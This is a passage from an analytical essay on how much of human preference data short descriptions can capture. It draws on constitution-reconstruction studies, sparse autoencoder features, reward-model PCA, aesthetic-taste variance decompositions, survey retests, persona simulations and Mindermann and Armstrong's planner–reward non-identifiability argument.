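Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two sets of choices match, and $n$ is the largest number of principles allowed, which was five in most of the experiments. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model receives one comparison at a time and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
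2. A program turns each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar principles together.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and records whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to recover the original choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of them. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

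In one test, Findeis and colleagues used 30 invented comparisons that followed three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. These tastes are arbitrary, but three bits would specify them to anyone who already knew the three questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 37.8% of the choices without a list of principles and 86.7% with a list of five. Lists of three principles could in theory have covered everything, but they averaged only 75%. Each list was scored on the same 30 comparisons used to produce it, so the test shows that the method can put a rule into words, but not that the rule will hold for new cases. A small reward model trained on the same 30 comparisons matched all of them, possibly by memorising the answers.

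Findeis and colleagues tested the lists on real choices using AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by four people. They wrote the lists from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, matched the majority of the four judges 68.5% of the time with a list and 72.6% without one. The researchers suggest that the model already captured people's preferences in more detail than the list did, and that the list narrowed its focus to a few points.

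They then reversed every choice, as if people always preferred the worse answer. GPT-4o's score without a list fell to 26.9%, and a five-sentence list raised it to 66.4%. Reversing the model's usual verdicts gave a higher score, 72.3%. An instruction to reverse them takes only one bit, so nearly all the information behind these predictions was already in the model.

### What the model adds to the list

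Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using lists of 30 principles, six language models and three data sets. Besides AlpacaEval, they used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics with people from many backgrounds. On comparisons not used to write the lists, the models averaged 64.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The averages were about 68% on PRISM, 65% on AlpacaEval and 60% on Chatbot Arena.

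We can convert these accuracies into bits. If a prediction is right with probability $p$ and the mistakes follow no pattern, recording the true answer once the prediction is known takes

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

bits. For $p = 0.65$ this is about 0.93, compared with 1 bit for recording the answer outright, so the prediction saves about 0.07 bits per comparison. The list has a length too. If each principle takes seven words at 10 bits a word, 30 of them take about 2,100 bits, and the list pays for itself only after some 32,000 comparisons. Clifford and colleagues had at most 800 comparisons to write each list from. Over a million comparisons, the list would save about 66,000 bits, which is a good return on 2,100, but it would leave more than 90% of the record unexplained.

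This calculation doesn't count the model, although the list can't produce a verdict without it. If one principle favours brief answers and another favours complete ones, the list doesn't specify which should win when they conflict, so whatever applies the list has to decide. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping the lists fixed and changing how the principles were combined. In one version, a language model read the whole list and gave a verdict. In another, each principle that applied cast a vote and the majority won. The other methods in the table below used either the most accurate principle that applied or a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through a series of questions about the votes.

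| How the principles are combined | Accuracy, original lists | Accuracy, refined lists | Agreement with the language model, original lists | Agreement with the language model, refined lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

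With the original lists, the language model and the majority vote agreed only 73.4% of the time. Someone with the list and the majority's verdicts might still need up to 0.84 more bits per comparison to work out the model's. Interpretations of a single principle also varied. When two models both treated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time, while a repeat run of one model matched its first run 80.5% of the time.

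A full description of the choices therefore has to include the model. Let $X$ be the pairs of answers, $Y$ the people's choices, $c$ the list, $M$ the model and $b$ the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. Up to small terms,

$$K(Y \mid X) \le K(M) + |c| + b$$

The 2,100 bits cover only $|c|$ and leave out $M$, which may have billions of adjustable numbers. A developer who already has the model can ignore $K(M)$, but a different model may produce different verdicts from the same list. For example, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached 66.4% on the reversed AlpacaEval choices, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 39.5% with the same lists.

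Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the lists. Many of the original principles were very narrow, such as one that favoured "more specific hashtags". In 11 of the 18 combinations of model and data set, at least half the chosen principles applied to fewer than 5% of the training comparisons. The refined method discards weak candidates early and rewrites promising ones after showing a model some cases where they fail. The resulting principles are broader and often include exceptions, such as favouring complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Refinement raised the language model's accuracy by only one point, which is within the margin of error, but raised the majority vote's by nearly four. It seems mostly to have added to the list some of what the language model had already been supplying on its own.

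The decision trees did worst, and Clifford and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why. For an odd number $d$ of votes, any tree that reproduces majority voting exactly needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints. The tree can output "first answer" only after checking at least $(d+1)/2$ votes for it, since otherwise the unchecked votes could overturn the result. Each endpoint with that output therefore covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ of the $2^{d-1}$ voting patterns that favour the first answer. With 29 votes, the tree needs at least 16,384 endpoints to express majority voting, which can be stated in a few words of English.

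Lists with different principles can reach similar accuracy. On PRISM, a list written by DeepSeek v3.1 reached 65.7% and one written by GPT-4o mini reached 66.0%. The DeepSeek list included understanding the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while the GPT-4o mini list included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. The comparisons didn't contain enough information to choose between the two lists.

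### A few readable features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for structure in preference data without having a language model guess the reasons for each choice. They compute an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each answer in a pair and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, represents each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model examines pairs where a feature is strongly active and describes that feature in words, for example as the use of emojis. A logistic regression, which predicts yes/no outcomes, then estimates how each feature affects the chance that people choose an answer, controlling for the answer's length.

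They applied the method to seven data sets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, and compared the features with a reward model trained on the same choices. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a predictor gives the first answer a higher probability of winning in a random pair where it won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They report these scores for five of the data sets:

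| Data set | AUC of the reward model | AUC of the 32 features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. The features also capture 84% of the gain that a simple predictor gets from the full embeddings. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a conference abstract on the same approach applied to six data sets, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

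These are shares of what another model could predict, not of people's choices or values. On Chatbot Arena, the features capture 93% of the reward model's gain, but the reward model itself gets less than halfway from guessing to perfect prediction. A better reward model would make every share smaller. The low figure for HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, may be partly because the features describe the answers but not the question. When Movva and colleagues let a predictor combine information from both, its AUC on that data set rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

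The features seem to reflect some of people's reasons. In Community Alignment, people choose among four answers written to express diverse values, and some participants explained their choices. The explanation matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Much of this structure belongs to a particular group of people or setting. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the answers that score highest on the refusal feature mostly refuse harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowers an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF. Findeis and colleagues compared two groups of PRISM participants with unusual tastes, and a list written from one group's choices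 matched 77% of those choices but only 38% of the other group's.

### Principal components of reward models

A reward model can also show how many separate directions people's preferences take. Its last layer multiplies a list of numbers $\phi$, which represents the question and the answer, by a list of weights $w$ to get a score. In one of the networks that Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, studied, $\phi$ has 2,048 numbers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, labelled partly by people and partly by GPT models, they computed the difference between the chosen and rejected answers:

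$$z_i = \phi(\text{chosen}_i) - \phi(\text{rejected}_i)$$

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a set of weights for scoring answers. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the first direction alone was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for weights trained in the usual way. Among the first 100 directions, most of those that scored answers well came before the fortieth.

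This suggests that a few dozen directions contain most of the usable structure, but the analysis makes little use of people's choices. It uses the average of $z_i z_i^T$, which records how the entries of $z_i$ vary together and stays the same if the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. Apart from the effect of centring the data, the components therefore describe how the answers differ rather than which ones people liked. The first component probably predicts choices so well because the network was already a reward model, whose earlier training had spread answers out by how much people liked them.

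Luo and colleagues then mixed the components to suit particular preferences, such as for humour or scientific rigour, using five examples of each. With 100 components, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single set of weights to 90.0%, and adding more brought little further gain. But using 100 random directions instead raised accuracy to 84.8%, almost three-quarters of the same improvement. In a larger network, a single set of weights scored 84.4% and the principal components scored 93.1%, while random directions scored between 82.3% and 87.5%, depending on how the researchers drew them.

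Principal components are also hard to put into words. When Movva and colleagues used them in place of their sparse features, only about 5 of the 32 components received a description that reliably matched their behaviour, compared with about 20 of the sparse features. Each component is a list of 2,048 numbers, so writing out 100 of them takes about 200,000 numbers, and using them also requires the network that computes $\phi$.

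### Agreement between raters as a ceiling

No shared description can predict everyone's choices perfectly, because people who see the same two answers sometimes choose differently. Let $a$ be the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree on a comparison, and let $C$ be the best accuracy that any shared rule could have in predicting one rater's choice. If a fraction $q$ of raters favour the more popular answer, two raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and the best guess is right with probability $q$. Averaging over comparisons gives

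$$a \le C \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals the rate of agreement when raters are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. For a given rate of agreement, it is highest when the majority is the same size on every comparison. If raters agreed 65% of the time, for example, the ceiling would be between 65% and 77%.

The studies of lists and features score models against people's recorded choices and don't compare raters with one another, so we can't get $a$ from their accuracies. On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, people usually judge answers to their own prompts, so there is no second judgement to compare. AlpacaEval has four judgements for every comparison, which is enough to calculate $a$. But Findeis and colleagues tested their lists against the majority of the four, with ties broken at random, and a majority is easier to predict than one person. If 77% of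 people favoured the same answer in every comparison, a rule that always picked that answer would match a single rater 77% of the time and the majority of four about 87% of the time.

Even without a figure for $a$, the lists' average accuracy of about 65% seems to be below the highest achievable. GPT-4o reached 72.6% on AlpacaEval without a list, and one of the refined lists in Clifford and colleagues' study reached 75.0% there by majority vote, though both tests were small. The gap is proportionally larger when measured in bits. A rule right 77% of the time would save about 0.22 bits per comparison, more than three times as much as one right 65% of the time.

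Movva and colleagues use their reward model's accuracy as an estimate of the best achievable accuracy. On Community Alignment, the model was right 68.6% of the time, and a version with more than twice as many parameters was right 68.7% of the time. This may mean that the models had found nearly all the shared structure, or that both lacked the same information. The variation that even the best possible model could not predict is a mixture of personal detail and noise.

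### What chatbot comparisons leave out

A comparison can reveal a preference only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers always reflect secular values, or both always reflect traditional ones, the choices don't show which values people prefer. Movva and colleagues found that answers varied differently in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, although participants in both had instructions to talk about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss a subject. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to write four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in what they recommended.

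People's choices also reveal little about their views on problems that chatbots rarely cause. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compared the reasons people gave for choosing particular answers with what PRISM participants had written beforehand about how AI should behave. The reasons were mostly about direct, correct and helpful answers, while fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. If a model already avoids abusive replies, its users have few chances to reject one, however much they would object to it.

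In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and gets two answers that both ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one, complaining that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A program that extracts rules from such choices might instead produce the rule that people like detail.

The people who supplied these comparisons were mostly choosing between pieces of text, so a short description of their choices might tell us little about how they decide where to live, whether to have children or how much to sacrifice for a friend. Even when an answer raises something important, they may be judging whether it is relevant to the conversation. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters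 of the participants place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Someone who asks for elegant outfits for a formal event and is told to try thrift shops for the sake of the planet may prefer the other answer and still care a great deal about the environment.

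## How much of one person's taste is stable but unpredictable?

Someone who rejects the advice about thrift shops today might accept it tomorrow, so researchers have to ask again, as with tea and coffee. If several people judge the same things twice, the variation in their judgements divides into a part they share, a part peculiar to each person that recurs when they judge again, and noise. Personal arbitrary detail can come only from the second of these.

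### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose Anna and Ben each rate a landscape and a portrait from 1 to 7, and rate them again a week later.

| | First rating | Second rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, landscape | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Anna, portrait | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben, landscape | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, portrait | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The overall average rating is 4. The landscape averages 5 and the portrait 3, so shared taste moves each picture 1 point from the overall average. On average, Anna rates the landscape 1 point above its average and the portrait 1 point below, and Ben does the opposite. These differences are personal taste. Each individual rating is also 1 point away from that person's own average for the picture, which is noise. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 3, with shared taste, personal taste and noise each contributing 1. A real study needs far more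 ratings and has to allow for the noise that remains in the averages.

In general, person $j$'s rating of item $s$ on occasion $t$ is

$$x_{jst} = \mu + a_s + b_j + c_{js} + e_{jst}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is how much people in general like the item, $b_j$ is how generous the person's ratings are overall, $c_{js}$ is the person's own liking for that item, and $e_{jst}$ is noise. The beholder index is the personal share of stable taste:

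$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

For Anna and Ben it is 0.5. This version leaves out $b_j$, which may only reflect how people use the scale. Another version includes $b_j$ as personal taste.

The variance of $c$ is an upper limit on arbitrary detail, because some of it may be predictable from a person's general preferences. Suppose Anna rates a hundred pictures, and her general preference for landscapes over portraits accounts for 70% of her personal variance. A learner that uses this preference to predict her ratings misses only the other 30%, which is a tenth of the total variance.

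### Faces, paintings and voices

The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced this method for judgements of attractiveness. *Once more* (Hönekopp, 2006) reported three experiments with varied faces and raters, in which shared and private taste mattered about equally. Personal tastes cancel out in an average, so average ratings can be very reliable even when individuals disagree. That reliability is partly why experts had previously given the impression that people largely share their standards. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while two individuals' ratings correlated at about 0.40.

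Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings, then rated them again a week later. Half of them had instructions to follow their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Faces | Abstract paintings |
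|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Personal taste for particular items | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| How generous a person's ratings are | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 22.6% |

Small differences between the two sessions account for the rest. The beholder index is 0.36 for faces and 0.74 for paintings. We can also express personal taste in bits. If the personal part and the noise are normally distributed, and the learner already knows the shared part and how the person uses the scale, one rating supplies

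$$\frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\text{personal variance}}{\text{noise variance}}\right)$$

bits about the person's own liking for the item. That is about 0.63 bits for a face and 0.81 for a painting. The two are closer than the index suggests, because the index is low for faces partly because people share so much taste in them.

These percentages depend on the pictures as well as the people. If all the faces were about equally attractive by common standards, the ratings would have little shared variation, and the percentage attributed to private taste would be larger. Leder and colleagues therefore chose a varied set. They also told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as other people would. Their index fell only to 0.27 for faces and 0.68 for paintings. So a stable personal pattern in someone's ratings may partly reflect their beliefs about what others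 like, and isn't always their own taste.

Dividing the correlation between different people's ratings by the correlation between one person's first and second ratings gives a rough estimate of how much stable judgement is shared. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports correlations of 0.79 between people and 0.87 within one person for judgements of gender from unfamiliar faces, so about 91% is shared. For judgements of how dominant someone looks, the correlations are 0.37 and 0.62, so about 60% is shared.

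Taste seems more personal for things people make than for natural things. Vessel and colleagues, whose work Leder and colleagues discuss, found less agreement about artworks and architecture than about faces and landscapes. They suggested that artworks matter less for behaviour, which leaves more room for personal associations. But *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that people's preferences also differ greatly for voices, which are natural.

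Twin studies can show whether a learner could predict someone's taste from family background. In 2015, Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their colleagues studied twins' face preferences, alongside an online test that drew more than 35,000 participants, according to Medical News Today. They estimated that two people's preferences agree about 50%. Even identical twins disagreed, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, mostly because of experiences unique to each person. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* extends this to scenes and abstract images, for which relatives' ratings were only slightly more alike than strangers'. (Genes had a larger effect on how typical a person's taste was.) Knowing someone's genome or parents would therefore help a learner very little in predicting their taste in pictures.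 Knowing the relevant experiences might help more, but the learner would first have to identify them.

### Answering the same question twice

The same method applies to opinions, where noise is often larger than people expect. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, gave people a question with two possible answers, then several similar questions, then the first one again. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer within minutes, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin. People apparently didn't notice the repetition, since none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with the same design mentioned it.

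At least two kinds of population would produce the 23% figure. Everyone might have a settled preference but give the opposite answer 13% of the time. Or 54% of people might have perfectly stable preferences while the other 46% have none and answer at random. A learner could discover a preference for everyone in the first population, but for only 54% of people in the second.

Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two populations, because in both about 65% of people would give the same answer all three times. Asking a fourth time would help, because about 8% of people in the first population would give each answer twice, compared with 17% in the second.

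Jenke and King's view is closer to the first case. They argue that people have preferences on major issues and that much of the instability comes from randomness in how people respond. In four experiments they rewrote flawed questions, and the better wording didn't make answers significantly more stable in any of them. They also cite decades of research in which ordinary people's attitudes rarely change without a reason. This is good evidence against the idea that people in general have no opinions, but many individuals could still have none on a particular question.

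### Simulating a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can predict a person's answers from an account of their life. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then took several surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life and attitudes, and played economic games for money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games. A language model read each participant's interview and answered the questions in their place.

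The 2024 version reported a score of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this means 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, not 85% of answers correct. A 2026 revision, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw accuracy on 150 survey questions:

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
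| Age, race, politics and other demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by 79.5% makes these results look better than they are. The simulation with interviews and surveys would score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%.

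It is also possible to do better than 79.5%. When someone answers twice, there is noise in both answers, while a prediction of their settled answer has to match only one noisy answer. Suppose a person's two answers agree with probability $a$ and vary independently around unchanged tendencies. By an argument like the earlier one about raters, the best accuracy $C$ available to someone who knew those tendencies exactly satisfies

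$$a \le C \le \sqrt{a}$$

for any number of possible answers. Here that means between 79.5% and about 89%. The trained model is therefore 4 to 14 percentage points short of the best possible. Perfect knowledge of each person would add 20 to 30 points to the accuracy of the most common answer, and the model gained 16 of them. So for these questions, somewhere between half and four-fifths of what was stable and personal was predictable from other things the person had said.

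Some of this success came from looking up answers rather than inferring them. In a sample of 200 participants, the interview already contained the answer to 10.5% of the questions and gave a reasonable basis for inferring another 31%. Participants had stated or implied only 24% of their views on social and moral questions, and facts about their lives were much easier to find. The survey also asks mostly about subjects such as politics, religion and family, on which one opinion often predicts another, and not about tastes in things like mugs.

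A small part of an interview can be enough to predict a person's answers almost as accurately as the whole. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth gave about three-quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographics. We would expect this if we could predict most of the structure in someone's answers from a few broad facts.

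In the economic games, by contrast, the simulation with interviews and surveys did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation's error was 0.29 and the average's was 0.28, while people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by only 0.21 on average. People seem to have stable habits in sharing and trusting that they don't reveal in two hours of conversation. However, a trained model that gave nearly everyone the same answer had an error of 0.24, so the stable personal part may be fairly small.

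Later work has found that a plausible simulation may not match the person it is meant to represent. Peng and colleagues (2026) found that simulations based on demographics tend to resemble a generic person, and Park and colleagues confirmed this in their revision. Their demographic simulation agreed with one given no information about the participant 75% of the time, but with the actual participant only 61% of the time. When the simulation used interviews and surveys, it agreed with the no-information simulation 64% of the time and with the participant 73% of the time.

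### Do chatbot users disagree about the best model?

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, looked for personal taste among users of Chatbot Arena. They ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. On average, a user's ranking correlated with the overall ranking at 0.43 using Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts two scores after each contest, but at only 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

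Sparse data could explain much of this. The users averaged 59 different queries each, and every vote involves two of the 20 models, so an average user judged each model about six times. Suppose all 115 people had identical tastes, and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six votes per model, chance would add variation of about 20 points, so the correlation between one user's results and the true win rates would be only

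$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2}} = 0.6$$

For someone with 25 votes it would be about 0.43, the same as the average that Gârbacea and colleagues found with Elo ratings.

The 0.04 figure is hard to take as a measure of taste because it comes from the same votes as the 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo ratings may smooth individual preferences towards the aggregate. But each user's ratings depend only on that user's votes, so they contain no information about other users' votes. A more likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry model is unstable with so few votes. For example, if one of the rated models wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting strength is infinite. To find out how much of the disagreement is real, one could split each user's votes into random halves and see whether the halves give similar rankings.

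Some of the real disagreement probably has causes that a learner could find. People who ask about programming may prefer different models from people who want stories. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's Elo ratings of the models from the topics and style of that user's queries, with 35% less error than when they used the average ratings for everyone. With Bradley–Terry scores, the error was 12% lower. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users and had chosen its design using the same 18, so the improvement may be smaller for new users.

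In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied answers that language models had adapted to particular users. The scores from reward models trained to judge these answers correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. However, the ratings came from three hired annotators, not from the users, and the annotators' own ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another. Even a perfect model of the annotators' shared taste would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.325}$, or 0.57, with any one annotator's ratings. The reward models fell short of that, but the result is only weak evidence of how well a model could predict the users' own preferences.

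### Preferences that the question creates

Retesting assumes that people had a preference before anyone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no preference, or build one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People may choose A over B in a direct comparison but score B higher when they rate the two separately. They may also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which describe the same facts.

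The behavioural economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a related effect in 2003 that they called coherent arbitrariness. They asked students whether they would buy products such as wine and chocolates at a price given by the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the highest price they would pay. Those with higher digits named much higher prices, but the students still valued the products sensibly relative to each other, such as by naming a higher price for the better of two wines.

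The experiment shows that a stated price can depend on an irrelevant number even when someone's prices form an orderly pattern. The students may still have had preferences among the products, because the digits affected the level of the prices much more than their order. Retesting might not reveal the effect of the digits. If the students had remembered their prices and repeated them a week later, an analysis of variance would have counted that effect as stable personal taste.

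In studies of choice blindness, experimenters secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with 50 annotators choosing between chatbot answers. On four trials each, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the rejected answer instead. They detected only 9% of the swaps, and some praised details of an answer they had just rejected. Wu reports that earlier experiments found detection rates of 13% for choices between faces and 33–50% for moral and political attitudes.

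People who fail to notice a swap may still have a preference. The annotators saw one unlabelled answer with nothing to compare it to, so they may have forgotten which one they had picked. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some sign of awareness. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close calls. To test whether the choices were stable, Wu would have had to show the annotators the same pairs again. Other experiments that Wu cites provide stronger evidence that preferences can change. In those, swaps affected people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions.

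Ghafouri and colleagues propose several signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes. The choice of test can affect the results. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from one data set, the majority judgment about harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

The first three signs fit arbitrary detail as well as structure, but the last, coherence, doesn't. Someone who has chosen the blue mug every morning for years has a genuine preference, even if it fits with nothing else they like. A learner that also required coherence would discard the preferences it can't infer from the others.

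## Does a short description of behaviour reveal what a person values?

A habit can last for years and predict exactly what someone will do without being something they value. Many smokers, for example, say they want to stop. For such a smoker, a program that predicted every cigarette she smoked would describe her behaviour well, but it wouldn't show whether she likes smoking more than she minds the risks or keeps failing to do what she wants. A helpful friend would leave her alone if she likes smoking more, and hide her cigarettes if she keeps failing to stop.

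Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe training chatbot reward models as inverse reinforcement learning, so the smoker's problem also arises for pairwise comparisons.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into actions, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The result is a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every situation.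 A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The learner has to infer the pair from the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so it can't learn anything more from further observation.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. If a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the worst possible loss.

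That isn't surprising by itself. Any set of observations fits countless theories, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. But Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because three misleading pairs are easy to build from any policy:

| What the planner does | Reward function | What the person wants, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
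| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person actually does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what they do |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person actually does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |

To see why these degenerate pairs are simple, take any compatible pair, including the true one. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy. Another short program can turn the policy into any row of the table. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

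$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ covers the two short programs and doesn't depend on the person. No compatible pair can therefore be more than $c$ bits simpler than the ones in the table. (This assumes an ordinary programming language, in which $c$ is small.)

Any pair of planner $p$ and reward function $R$ can also be reversed. Let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of a reward function before applying $p$. Then $-p$ with $-R$ produces the same behaviour as $p$ with $R$, and takes only a few more bits to describe. So if a correct account of someone's values is simple, the theory that they want the exact opposite and are extremely bad at getting it is almost as simple.

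### Two explanations of a smoker

Suppose the smoker throws away her last cigarette every Sunday and says she wants to stop, but accepts one whenever a colleague offers it on Monday. Perhaps a cigarette gives her 4 units of pleasure and later does 6 units of harm, but her planner halves everything that isn't immediate. On Monday the pleasure is immediate, so the cigarette seems worth 4 − 3 = 1 and she takes it. On Sunday the pleasure and harm of smoking it later are both in the future, so it seems worth 2 − 3 = −1 and she throws it away. By her own values, each cigarette she smokes is a mistake that leaves her 2 units worse off.

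Or perhaps she plans perfectly, a cigarette does only 3 units of harm, and she gets 2 units of satisfaction from throwing the cigarette away on Sunday and talking of stopping. Keeping it would be worth only 4 − 3 = 1, so she throws it away. On Monday the colleague's cigarette is also worth 1, so she takes it. Her behaviour is the same, but in this case hiding the cigarettes would not help her.

Watching her for another year of Sundays and Mondays wouldn't distinguish these explanations. Someone could check whether she still throws the cigarette away when nobody is watching, but if she does, adding a reward for private gestures would make that consistent with perfect planning too. Simplicity is a weaker test than it seems, because the degenerate pairs stay within $c$ bits of the simplest pair however she behaves, even if enough added rewards would make the perfect-planning explanation look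 contrived.

### Could the true pair still be the simplest?

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but they did not prove that the true pair is further from it. The shortest program for the smoker's behaviour might compute what she wants and then how she goes wrong, in which case the true pair would be about as simple as any other.

They doubt this because the true pair has to specify more than behaviour. In the experiment where students' prices followed their social security numbers, it would have to include how large a mistake each price was, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* similarly argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. Let $B$ record how far each action falls short of the person's own goals. Up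 to small terms,

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) + K(B \mid \pi)$$

This makes the true pair much more complex than the policy only if $B$ is hard to compute from the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, that some change their minds after hearing an argument, and that philosophers and economists have searched for a simple method without success. This evidence is suggestive, and they present the claim as a conjecture.

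The argument from the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be only a few bits longer, and a different programming language could change which of the two is shorter. A preference for short descriptions is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Assumptions that observation doesn't supply

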